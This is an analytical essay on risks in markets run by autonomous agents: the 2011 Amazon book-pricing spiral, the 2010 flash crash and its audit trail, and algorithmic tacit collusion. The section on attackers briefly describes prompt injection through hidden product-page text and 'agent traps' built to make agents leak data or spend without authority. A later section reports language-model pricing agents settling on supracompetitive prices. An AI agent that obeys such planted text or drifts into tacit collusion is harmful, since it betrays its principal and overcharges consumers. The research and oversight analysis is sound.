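# Security, opacity and emergent behaviour in economies of autonomous agents

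## What an economy of autonomous agents is, and three questions to ask of it

An economy of autonomous agents is a set of markets in which software makes offers, trades or payments without a person approving each step. Such programs have traded shares for decades. They also set prices in online shops, and since 2025 some, running on large language models, have browsed and bought much as human customers do. Economists, computer scientists and lawyers study these markets largely because of what can happen when the programs interact. In the spring of 2011, a very simple and well-documented early case involved two Amazon sellers and an out-of-print book about flies.

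### Two pricing programs and one book

In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), the biologist Michael Eisen describes how a colleague went to buy Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, a standard work of developmental biology from 1992. Amazon listed fifteen used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* gives the price of the other as $2,198,177.95. Eisen kept checking the page over the following days until he saw the pattern. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

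A full round therefore multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.2684, so after n rounds the price was its starting level times 1.2684ⁿ. At that rate a price doubles in about three rounds (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.2684 = 2.9) and goes from $100 past $1 million in 39. The published figures fit these multipliers. On the first day one price was 1.270589 times the other, and ten rounds from $2,198,177.95 give a price within $50 of the peak that Eisen recorded on 18 April, $23,698,655.93 plus $3.99 shipping. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed, to $134.97. If the climb had started from about that level, it would have taken 51 rounds to reach the peak, or about seven weeks at one round a day with neither seller stepping in.

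Neither rule looks foolish on its own. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than any other seller. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not own the book, relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer, and priced high enough to cover the cost of then buying profnath's copy. Either program would have settled on a price at once if its rival's price had been fixed. But because each program set its price as a multiple of the other's, prices would climb without limit if the product of the two multipliers was above 1 and sink towards zero if it was below 1. Neither formula included a cost, a measure of demand or a ceiling.

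This is an emergent outcome, meaning a result of agents interacting that nobody built or told any single agent to produce. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) uses a stricter definition, which requires that nobody can deduce or explain the behaviour of the whole from that of its individual components. The book price arguably doesn't meet that definition, since anyone who knew both multipliers could have predicted it to the dollar. The looser definition is better for oversight, because neither seller knew both multipliers, and an outcome can be harmful even if somebody could have predicted it.

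### Agents and their principals

An autonomous economic agent is software that makes offers, trades or payments for someone without approval of each step. Both repricing programs were such agents, even though each performed only a single multiplication. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. In 2011 the principals were the two sellers, and each program did exactly what its principal had set it to do.

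That last point is weaker for a language-model agent, an autonomous agent whose decisions come from a large language model connected to tools such as a web browser or a payment account. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) suggest that such an agent might one day be told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. No principal can spell out in advance everything that such an order permits and forbids. Hadfield and Koh compare this problem to incomplete contracts in employment and trade, but note that training adds a further gap between what the model's designers rewarded and what it learned. They write that such agents do optimise, but "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing".

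### Planned or spontaneous, sealed or open

Nobody had designed Amazon's marketplace for pricing programs to interact, and the prices those programs set were real offers to customers. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, classifies agent economies by these two features. It uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents transact with one another. Such an economy is intentional if someone builds it for a purpose, such as safe experiment, and spontaneous if it arises as a side effect of many people adopting agents. It is also more or less permeable, depending on how much events inside it can affect the human economy outside, and the reverse.

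A laboratory simulation is planned and sealed. A supervised pilot in which agents manage a university campus's power supply, as Tomašev and colleagues suggest, would be planned and open. The fly book case was spontaneous and open. Spontaneous and sealed examples are hard to find, though Tomašev and colleagues allow that some separation may arise by itself where people and agents have practical trouble dealing with each other. Whether an economy is sealed also affects how to read evidence from it. Sealed experiments can be controlled and repeated, but no customer in them loses money and no thief has a reason to try hard.

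They expect the spontaneous and open kind to prevail unless somebody changes course, mostly for reasons of coordination. Firms and households adopt agents one at a time, each for their own purposes. Common technical standards, such as Google's Agent2Agent protocol and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, then let those agents deal with outside tools and with one another, so an economy can appear without anyone deciding to create it. A perfectly sealed economy would be useless, because the agents' work has value only if its results reach people. Permeability depends on everybody's choices and no single actor controls it, so closing the boundary would take joint action by many parties, each of which may do better by staying connected. The authors worry that with an open boundary, the damage from something like the flash crash of May 2010 would spread into the wider economy. As partial insulation,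 they suggest separate currencies for agents, with human oversight of the exchange into ordinary money.

This premise is supported by an argument, without measurements or probabilities. Events in 2026 fit it fairly well, except that some impermeability has appeared without a plan. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that retailers disagree about how far to let shopping agents into their sites, and that Amazon blocks outside agents. This impermeability is narrow, because a retailer that blocks agents protects itself while the same agents go on spending the same money at other retailers.

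### What can an attacker do?

Three questions apply to every class of agent economy: what can an attacker do, what can an outsider reconstruct, and what does the economy as a whole do that no participant intended?

An attacker would have needed only arithmetic to exploit the two booksellers. Eisen and the people he talked to quickly began wondering how to exploit rivals whose prices they could predict to the fifth significant digit. Language-model agents are open to a wider range of attacks, because their instructions and the material they work on both arrive as text. In prompt injection, an attacker places text where an agent will read it so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions. For example, a product page might contain an instruction, invisible to human shoppers, for visiting agents to prefer that product. Tomašev and colleagues describe a broader class of "agent traps", which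 are websites and other inputs crafted to make agents reveal private information, spend money without authority or enter into contracts.

Other attacks falsify the agents' surroundings without changing their instructions. One party can run many accounts that look independent, known as Sybil identities, to claim many shares of something meant for one person each or to supply a crowd of satisfied customers. In wash trading, someone trades with themselves or with a partner to make activity look larger than it is. Both occur in ordinary markets, where reputation is part of the usual defence, but a ruined rating deters only someone who has to keep it. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) examines when reputation alone can discipline an agent whose controller can abandon its identity and create another without substantial consequences.

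### What can an outsider reconstruct?

Opacity means that an outsider cannot tell what happened, who acted for whom, or why. In a market it comes in at least four kinds, and fixing one can leave the others in place. Discussions of AI often overlook this and treat opacity as a single property of neural networks.

Opacity of the model's reasoning is the familiar kind. Hadfield and Koh point out that current language models have hundreds of billions of parameters, and that how and why they work remains largely mysterious. *Data over dialogue* (2025) summarises Jenna Burrell's three sources of opacity: deliberate concealment, the observer's lack of technical knowledge, and a mismatch between high-dimensional mathematics and human reasoning. Only the last is a property of the model itself. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that decision-makers choose how opaque to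 be when they choose their algorithms, that explainable models often perform nearly as well, and that an operator can often disclose something useful even when the model is hard to explain. The argument about performance may not apply to agents that bargain in ordinary language, because no explainable model of similar ability is available. The argument about disclosure does apply, because a firm that cannot explain its agent's reasoning can still hand over the instructions it gave and the list of what the agent bought.

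Even when every step of an agent's reasoning is on file, it can be unclear whom the agent acts for. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, imagines an intrusion into a computer network where the logs show that an agent called itself "Claude 6.1-Agent". The name points to Anthropic, which made the model, but doesn't show who sent the agent. The paper argues that a court cannot consider negligence until someone ties the act to a person. Platforms have a related problem. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) observes that an agent that logs in with its user's valid password and carries no identifying data looks the same as a malicious bot. Proposals to register agents are meant to close this gap, but they face a fair objection. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) argues that a person or small business has good reason not to reveal a legal identity to every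 platform and trading partner, since intermediaries have a record of exploiting what they learn. Accountability and privacy are compatible if a court can find out whom an agent acts for but platforms and trading partners cannot.

Even the parties to a transaction may not be able to see all of it. In late 2026, retailers could see shopping agents arrive but could not connect the visits to sales, according to PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* (2026).

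Opacity of the collective pattern is the least discussed kind and probably the hardest to fix with better logs. Different people and organisations control the agents in a market, so there may be no single party with access to the state of the whole, as Tomašev and colleagues note. Profnath's records, however complete, would have shown only a program undercutting a rival by 0.17 per cent each day, as intended, and the spiral could be seen only by comparing the two sellers' price histories.

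### What an audit needs

For public oversight, auditability means that a democratic body with legal powers can obtain records, tie actions to principals, reconstruct events and understand them. These bodies are the legislatures, courts, regulators and public auditors that answer to voters directly or through law. An audit by one of them needs five things.

- It needs access to the records, whoever holds them.
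- It needs attribution, a chain from each action back to a principal.
- It needs reconstruction: the events in order, with enough context to tell a routine purchase from a third attempt at a forbidden one.
- It needs intelligibility, since a perfect record that no official can interpret settles nothing.
- And it needs power to compel, for the cases in which the holder of the records would rather not share them.

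Engineers tend to use the word more narrowly. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) treats auditability as a property of the system itself and breaks it into five conditions: a usable record of the actions, coverage of the whole course of events, enough information to decide whether a rule was broken, a recoverable chain of responsibility, and protection of the evidence against tampering. The list reasonably leaves out access and the power to compel, because no software design can supply them. The engineering account adds precision about how records fail. In one of the paper's examples, an agent looks up customer data and then sends an email, and the log contains both acts. The log omits a first draft that a policy check blocked, a reworded second attempt and a human's approval of it. The paper also proves that if the record format leaves out a field that a rule depends on,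 nobody can decide from the record whether the agent obeyed the rule, however many events the log holds.

The time it takes to keep records seems a weak excuse for poor ones. In the same paper, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident entry added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, which is trivial for a shopping agent, though not for a high-speed trader. It is harder to record every way that agents influence each other. *AUDITA* (2026), a design for certified audits of groups of agents, relies on a shared message channel that records everything, but notes that an auditor working from that record cannot see influence outside the channel. Agents that affect each other through a public price, as the booksellers' programs did, send no messages. It is also unclear who would be responsible for the joint record. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore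 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, assign the task of keeping audit trails coherent across organisations to whoever operates the layer that coordinates the agents, but an open market may have no such operator.

Eisen got surprisingly far by these standards with a web browser. He had access to the prices because they were public, he reconstructed their sequence, and the mechanism was easy to understand because it consisted of two multipliers. But he could trace the prices only to two trading names. He couldn't compel bordeebook to answer, so he could only guess why anyone would price a book at 1.27 times a competitor's offer.

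### What does the whole do that no participant intended?

Emergent outcomes can be harmless, as the ordinary competitive price is. The concern is outcomes that hurt people and that no test of a single agent would reveal. A runaway price is easy to notice, and somebody eventually resets it. Tacit collusion, in which prices stay above the competitive level without any agreement between the sellers, is harder to notice because buyers may never learn what they would otherwise have paid.

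Correlated behaviour means that agents make the same choices at the same time, for instance because they share a model or its training data. Hadfield and Koh explain that agents buying on people's behalf will misjudge what those people want, but that these mistakes do not distort market prices if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average zero. Suppose each of 10,000 agents misjudges the value of a product with a standard deviation of $10. If the errors are independent, the error of the average has a standard deviation of 10 cents. If any two agents' errors have a correlation of 0.1, that figure rises to about $3.16. Adding more agents barely helps, because the variance of the average cannot fall below the correlation times the variance of a single error. An attacker who finds one text that misleads a widely used model creates this kind of correlation.

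## The flash crash of May 2010 and the audit trail built after it

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, trading programs helped drive down prices across the US stock market and bring most of them back up, all in about half an hour. The staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, later reconstructed the episode. Most published figures for the day come from their joint report of 30 September 2010.

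### Minute by minute

Prices had been sliding since the morning on worries about Greek government debt. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index and trades electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). By 2:30 pm New York time, the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against further falls. The program sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. It finished in about twenty minutes. In an earlier sale, the same company had used a mix of manual and automated trading that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took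 more than five hours to sell.

High-frequency traders were among the first buyers. They use programs that trade within fractions of a second, and they try not to hold much for long. Arbitrageurs also bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. The high-frequency traders had built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold some 2,000 of them, and the E-mini fell about 3 per cent.

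By then, there were few buyers left who meant to keep the contracts. In the fourteen seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The regulators' staffs called this a "hot potato" effect. Waiting buy orders fell to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7 per cent to its low of 1,056.

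At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. A standing rule triggered such a pause when the next trades could set off a chain of automatic sell orders. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. The fund company's program kept selling through the recovery until about 2:51.

The strangest prices appeared in individual shares, after the futures had already begun to recover. Some shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for one cent. Many firms' systems had paused automatically because prices were moving so fast, and staff had to decide whether the data was right and how much risk they could bear. Some firms resumed trading but offered worse prices, and others stayed out. Orders to sell at any price then traded against "stub quotes", placeholder bids as low as a cent that dealers posted to meet their duty to quote and never expected anyone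 to accept.

About 2 billion shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 98 per cent of them within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price. The exchanges cancelled over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 securities, that took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from the 2:40 price. They did not cancel a sale at 55 per cent below it. According to the joint report's executive summary, reprinted in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010), stock indices were already down over 4 per cent on the day when they fell a further 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly.

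### How trading volume fed on itself

The selling program sold faster when trading volume rose, on the assumption that high volume meant the market could absorb more. That assumption is usually reasonable, but volume also rises when intermediaries pass the same contracts back and forth, and the program then sells faster even though no new buyers have arrived.

A simple model shows the size of the effect. Let B be the volume that everyone else would trade in a minute anyway, and suppose that intermediaries trade each contract the program sells another k times among themselves. Total volume in minute t is then

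V(t) = B + 0.09 × (1 + k) × V(t − 1).

Volume settles at about 1.1 times B when k is 0 and about 2.2 times B when k is 5. In the second case, the program sells twice as fast as it would if nobody passed its contracts around. When k is above about 10, volume grows without limit, for the same reason that the booksellers' prices did. In a real market, the intermediaries would run out of money or become unwilling to keep trading before that happened.

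In the second half of the loop, falling prices led intermediaries to sell their holdings and other firms to withdraw from the market, so each further sale moved the price more. The fund company's program had no price limit, so falling prices did not slow it down.

### What the high-frequency traders did

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2010) used the exchange's transaction records to sort more than 15,000 accounts into six types by how they traded, and classed only 16 as high-frequency traders. They concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash, but that their response to the selling made prices more volatile. The later journal version of *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, compared 6 May with the previous three days and found that the high-frequency traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell.

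These findings make the crash a clearer case of an emergent outcome than a malfunction would have been, because the programs behaved as they did on any other day. They rarely held more than about 3,000 contracts in either direction, roughly 4 per cent of what the fund company wanted to sell. They traded so much that the market looked able to absorb a large sale, but they could hold few contracts. However, the study covers only futures, not shares, where the withdrawal of dealers produced one-cent trades.

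### The dispute over the cause

The CME objected to how prominently the official account featured the fund company's sale. In a response quoted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), the exchange said the 75,000 contracts made up 1.3 per cent of the day's volume of 5.7 million and less than 9 per cent of the volume traded while the program ran. It described the orders as legitimate hedging when the market's mood was already evident.

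The orders were legitimate, but the percentages are a poor guide to their effect, because they compare the sale with a total that counts contracts again each time traders passed them on. The exchange's figures imply that at least 833,000 contracts traded in about twenty minutes, or 15 per cent of the day's volume. A better comparison is with traders who were building or reducing positions for longer than a few minutes. According to the joint report, sellers in this group sold at least 80,000 contracts net between 2:32 and 2:45, while buyers in the group bought about 50,000 net. The fund company sold about 35,000 in that time. Without its sale, the two sides would have been roughly in balance if everyone else had behaved the same, which they probably wouldn't have. The sale cannot be the whole explanation, because the company sold more than half of its contracts after the low, while prices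 were recovering.

In April 2015 British police arrested a further suspect, Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. They acted at the request of the US authorities, who accused him of spoofing, or placing orders he intended to cancel before they traded. His program placed large sell orders slightly above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved, which gave other traders a false impression of heavy selling. On 6 May 2010 the orders were worth between $170 million and $200 million for more than two hours, and at times made up over a fifth of all visible sell orders. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to time already served and a year of home confinement.

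Sarao's guilty plea established that he had spoofed the market, but no trial tested whether he had caused the crash. The CFTC alleged only that he had contributed to the imbalance of orders that helped cause it. The economist Eric Aldrich, the astrophysicist Gregory Laughlin and the lawyer Joseph Grundfest later examined the market data and judged it highly unlikely that his spoofing was the cause. Two facts support them: he switched the program off at about 2:40, before the steepest fall, and he had used similar methods on many days without a crash. His orders may have helped to scare off buyers earlier in the afternoon, which would make him one contributor to the market's fragility, but a larger role is hard to defend.

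### Do circuit breakers work?

The five-second pause is the best-known evidence that stopping a market can help. A pause gives people time to check their data and lets buy orders collect. But it happened only once, after a fall of more than 5 per cent, and nobody knows what prices would have done without it. The market-wide circuit breakers of the time, which halted all share trading, were not triggered that day because they required a 10 per cent fall in the Dow Jones index, which lost about 9 per cent at its worst. After 2:30 pm, even a 10 per cent fall would not have triggered a halt.

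US regulators have since banned stub quotes and tightened the circuit breakers. Since 2013, a fall of 7 per cent in the S&P 500 stops all share trading for fifteen minutes, a fall of 13 per cent stops it again, and a fall of 20 per cent ends the trading day. The first two halts apply only before 3:25 pm. A separate mechanism called limit up-limit down keeps each share within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5 per cent either way for large companies. If the price stays at the edge of the band for fifteen seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The bands make trades like the one-cent sale of Accenture almost impossible.

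It is less clear whether halts calm a market. On 24 August 2015 the price bands set off nearly 1,300 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Some exchange-traded funds fell far below the value of the shares they held, partly because dealers could not price a fund while its components were paused. In March 2020 the 7 per cent breaker halted the whole market on four days. The exchanges concluded in their own review that the halts had worked as intended, but on 12 and 16 March the index closed 9.5 and 12 per cent down, well below the level at which trading had stopped. In January 2016 China introduced a fifteen-minute halt at 5 per cent and a full stop at 7 per cent. The two levels were so close that traders had reason to rush to sell after the first halt, before trading stopped altogether. The market hit both levels on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities suspended the scheme.

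None of these cases includes a comparable market without a circuit breaker, so they are weak evidence for or against breakers. They are consistent with the view that a short halt helps when buyers have stepped away briefly, as in the E-mini, and helps much less when bad news has changed what people think shares are worth.

### Reconstructing half an hour

The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) appeared twelve days after the crash. At a public meeting that month, officials said they could offer only preliminary findings because they still had an enormous amount of data to compile and review (CFTC and SEC minutes, 2010). The final report appeared 147 days after the crash. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists both reports.

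Futures trading was easier to reconstruct because all E-mini trading ran through one exchange, whose records tied each transaction to an account. Share trading was spread over many exchanges and private venues, and no single record tracked an order across them. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes the records available to investigators. The "electronic blue sheets", which brokers supply on request, name customers but cover only completed trades. An industry system called OATS recorded orders, but in 2010 it did not yet cover all listed shares. Exchanges also kept their own records. Merging these sources was slow and prone to error, partly because they lacked common fields for matching records.

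A list of completed trades leaves out cancelled orders and quotes that were never made, which matter a great deal in a crash. Dealers withdraw by cancelling their quotes and not making new ones, and spoofing consists almost entirely of cancelled orders. The SEC proposed a single cross-market record on 26 May 2010, less than three weeks after the crash. In 2012 it adopted Rule 613, which ordered the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, to build the Consolidated Audit Trail. The SEC approved their plan in 2016, and they reported the system complete in July 2024, fourteen years after the crash.

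### What the trail records and what it leaves out

The trail covers every order in US-listed shares and options, and in shares traded off the exchanges. It records where each order began, each firm that passed it on, every change, and its execution or cancellation. Each firm reports the steps it handled under its own order numbers. A central processor links these numbers so that an investigator can follow one order through several brokers and exchanges. A coded customer identifier connects the orders that one customer places through different brokers.

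The audit trail meets much of the need for reconstruction, one of the five needs of an audit. But it covers only securities, which do not include index futures, so it would omit the E-mini orders of the fund company, the high-frequency traders and Sarao. An investigator would still have to combine the trail with the futures exchange's records to explain how the crash spread from one market to the other.

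The audit trail is also limited by the accuracy of firms' clocks. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that the SEC's latest proposal would require firms to keep most clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time. Two compliant firms' clocks could still differ by 100 milliseconds, long enough for a fast program to react many times. An exchange's own records can establish the sequence of events on that exchange, but the sequence across firms may remain uncertain over the short intervals in which fast programs react. Even a perfect sequence of orders wouldn't include the rule that produced them, such as "sell 9 per cent of the last minute's volume". An investigator would have to ask the program's owner for the rule or infer it from the pattern of orders.

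### Who pays for it

In 2016 the SEC expected the audit trail to cost about $55.8 million a year. The first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. The main reason was volume. The plan had assumed about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system took in 154 trillion events in 2024. At that volume, the 2025 budget comes to about $1.60 per million events. After the SEC relaxed some requirements, the budget for 2026 fell to about $156 million.

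A 2023 SEC order allowed the exchanges and FINRA, which controlled the audit trail, to pass all their costs for it on to brokers. The trading firm Citadel Securities and the American Securities Association, a trade group, sued. Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025) reports that on 25 July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the order as arbitrary and capricious but left the audit trail intact. National Law Review's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model* (2025) notes that the court objected both to letting the exchanges and FINRA control the system without having to bear its costs and to the SEC's reliance on an outdated economic analysis.

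The audit trail stayed in operation. *SEC Rejects Call To Halt Consolidated Audit Trail Spending* (Corso, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the SEC told Citadel it would not act immediately to stop the operators from spending money collected under the old plan. In March the SEC approved a new model that splits the fees into thirds, one paid by the exchanges and FINRA, one by the buyer's broker and one by the seller's broker. The exchanges and FINRA may not pass on their third through a dedicated fee. The same two challengers went back to court within days, and the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, filed a brief supporting them in May.

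### Privacy and the constitution

Other objections would apply even if the audit trail were cheap. The New Civil Liberties Alliance argues in *In NCLA Amicus Win, Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC Order* (2025) that Congress never authorised the trail and that its fees amount to a tax no legislature passed. The American Securities Association has argued that collecting investors' personal details without a warrant breaches the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. A separate class action in Texas also disputes the SEC's authority. The SEC replies that the Securities Exchange Act lets it require records from exchanges and brokers, and that its rules allow the data to be used only for regulation. The 2025 ruling was based on the allocation of costs, so it did not settle the constitutional argument.

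The SEC has made concessions on personal data. In 2020 it let the operators stop collecting social security numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers, and in February 2025 it let them stop collecting the names, addresses and birth years of US individuals. An order of January 2026 made these changes permanent and extended them to foreigners and companies. Investigators can still follow one customer's trading under a code, but must now ask brokers who the customer is.

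That slows attribution and isn't obviously safer. Blue-sheet requests usually take up to ten business days, and the blue sheets do not contain the trail's codes, so investigators need separate manual requests to match a code to a name. One commenter told the SEC that a single blue-sheet response could hold tens or hundreds of thousands of unencrypted social security numbers. A better request system could fix much of this, and FINRA was considering one in early 2026. The worry about leaks is still reasonable. Randall (2026), in *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT*, reports that the American Securities Association cited an inquiry into leaked SEC case files as proof of the danger. That leak is better evidence of how the SEC handles confidential files than of how secure the trail is.

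### The proposal of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 613 and run the trail itself with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would report substantially the same data directly to the SEC or a body it appoints. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) puts the saving at more than $100 million a year. But the budget had already fallen by $92 million between 2025 and 2026, so the two figures may largely include the same cuts.

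Public funding would answer the complaint about an unlegislated tax, and Legis1 reports that Citadel, Nasdaq and FINRA all supported it. It would also let elected representatives vote regularly on whether the trail is worth its cost, and cut its funding if they chose. The surveillance objection would remain, and might grow stronger, since the government would own the database outright. Comments are open until 25 January 2027 and the SEC has set no date for a final rule. Under the current funding model, the operators lose the right to bill brokers after 31 March 2028.

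## Pricing algorithms that keep prices high without an agreement

The crash of 2010 was obvious within minutes, and investigators knew which half hour to reconstruct. Tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high without an agreement, can go on for years without any event that reveals it. Economists long thought it was rare outside markets with two or three sellers, because each seller can earn more for a while by undercutting the others, and people find it hard to settle on a high price without talking about it. Programs that learn from experience may reach a high price this way more easily than people do.

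### How two programs learn to punish a price cut

Many experiments use a simulated market from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Two sellers offer similar products that cost $1 each to make. In each round, both sellers set their prices simultaneously, and customers buy one of the products or neither. If each seller maximised its own profit in a single round, both would charge about $1.47, the competitive price. A single owner of both products would charge $1.92, the monopoly price. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reuses this market on a larger scale, where each seller earns 22.29 per round at the competitive price and 33.75 at the monopoly price.

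Suppose both sellers charge $1.92 and one cuts its price for a round. The most profitable cut is to about $1.66, which raises its profit by 7.4 to 41.2. If both then charge the competitive price in the next round, the seller that made the cut earns 11.5 less in that round than if both had charged $1.92, so it loses more than it gained. Sellers who expect this retaliation can therefore keep prices high without having promised each other anything.

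Q-learning, the method that Calvano and colleagues tested, trains a program by trial and error. The program keeps a table with one number, Q(s, p), for each situation s and each price p. The situation is the pair of prices that the two sellers charged in the last round, and the number estimates the total future profit from charging p in that situation. After each round the program updates one entry:

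new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [profit this round + δ × highest Q in the new situation].

Here α sets how fast new experience replaces old, and δ is the weight on profit one round later, 0.95 in the main experiment. Each program could choose among 15 prices, so its table had 3,375 numbers, one for each of the 15 prices in each of 15 × 15 situations. At first the program picked prices mostly at random, but as the rounds passed it more often picked the price with the highest number.

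The formula contains no rule about rivals, but the table can come to hold a punishment for price cuts. It has separate entries for "we both charged $1.90" and "I charged $1.90 and my rival charged $1.65", so the program can learn to charge a high price in the first case and a low price in the second. Once one program has learned this, a price cut brings the other program one good round followed by several poor ones, and the number for cutting in that other program's table falls. The first program's number for cutting falls in the same way once the second has learned to punish cuts.

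High prices could also mean that the programs had learned badly. To check, Calvano and colleagues forced one of two trained programs to cut its price for a single round. The other responded by cutting its own price, and both then gradually returned to their earlier prices. Poor learning alone would not explain this retaliation.

They measured the result as a profit gain:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

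The gain is 0 in a competitive market and 1 under monopoly. If the two sellers earned an average of 32 a round, the gain would be (32 − 22.29) ÷ (33.75 − 22.29) = 0.85. Calvano and colleagues found gains between about 0.7 and 0.9 across a wide range of settings. In their standard case, the gain fell from 0.85 with two sellers to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. In laboratory experiments, four human sellers who cannot talk to each other rarely keep prices up at all.

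### From the simulation to petrol stations

The main practical objection is how long training takes. At mid-range settings, the programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle. That would take over 2,300 years for a shop that changed its prices once a day, and 19 months for one that changed them every minute. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) also notes that competitors may be able to exploit such programs.

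A firm that first trains its program in a simulated market may not get high prices in the real one. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), Nicolas Eschenbaum, Filip Mellgren and Philipp Zahn matched trained programs with opponents they had not faced in training, and prices fell to the competitive level. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that prices also fell when they built into the programs the fact that a lower price sells more units. Some of the high prices in these experiments therefore come from crude learning and have little to do with threats.

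Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues accept part of this. In *Algorithmic Collusion* (2020), an article for competition authorities, they call the risk real but its seriousness still difficult to assess. Firms are nonetheless using more AI in pricing. Fish and colleagues cite research showing that AI's share of pricing jobs has grown more than tenfold since 2010, so some firms must be finding ways around the long training.

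The best field evidence comes from Germany, where petrol stations must report every price change to a public database and where pricing software became widely available in 2017. No public list showed which stations had bought the software, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how a station priced, such as how often it changed its prices and how quickly it reacted to rivals. Most of these changes happened around the time the software spread. A station might also buy software because its local market is changing, which would make the software's effect hard to separate from the market's. They therefore predicted each station's adoption from adoption across its whole brand, which one local market is unlikely to influence.

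Margins rose after stations adopted the software, but only at those with competitors nearby. This counts against the explanation that the software simply judges demand better, because a station with no competitors would profit from that too. For markets with two stations, Assad and colleagues reported in a 2020 working paper that margins rose by 28 per cent where both stations adopted the software and did not change where only one did. The margin is the gap between the pump price and the wholesale cost, so a 28 per cent rise on a margin of 8 cents a litre would add a little over 2 cents to the price. The increase began about a year after adoption, which is consistent with the programs needing time to learn.

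One obvious gap in the study is that the researchers never saw the software. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay have shown in theory that simple fixed rules can also raise prices if they react quickly to rivals. A seller gains little from cutting its price if a competitor matches the cut before customers notice. Drivers pay the same whether the software follows a fixed rule or has learned its strategy, but an investigator could read a matching rule from the program's settings, which isn't possible with a learned table of several thousand numbers.

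### Sellers that run on language models

A language model is already trained when a seller starts using it, so the biggest objection to Q-learning doesn't apply. Fish and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for both sellers in Calvano's market. In each round, an agent received its instructions, its unit cost, up to 100 rounds of price history and its notes from the previous round. It then wrote new notes and set a price. The instructions were to maximize long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The agents could communicate only through their prices, and nobody told them that the competitor was a program.

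Prices ended above the competitive level under both prompts tested, each in 21 runs of 300 rounds. A "profit" prompt told the agent not to take actions that undermine profitability, and led to profits close to the monopoly level. An "undercutting" prompt reminded the agent that pricing below its competitor usually sells more, and average profit under it was 28.6, a gain of 0.55. A merchant could write either prompt without intending to collude with competitors.

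The effect persisted after two years of progress in the models. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues ran the profit prompt on GPT-5.2 and got an average price of $1.79 and an average profit of 27.19, a gain of 0.43. This gain was smaller than GPT-4's with the same prompt, but still well above the competitive level.

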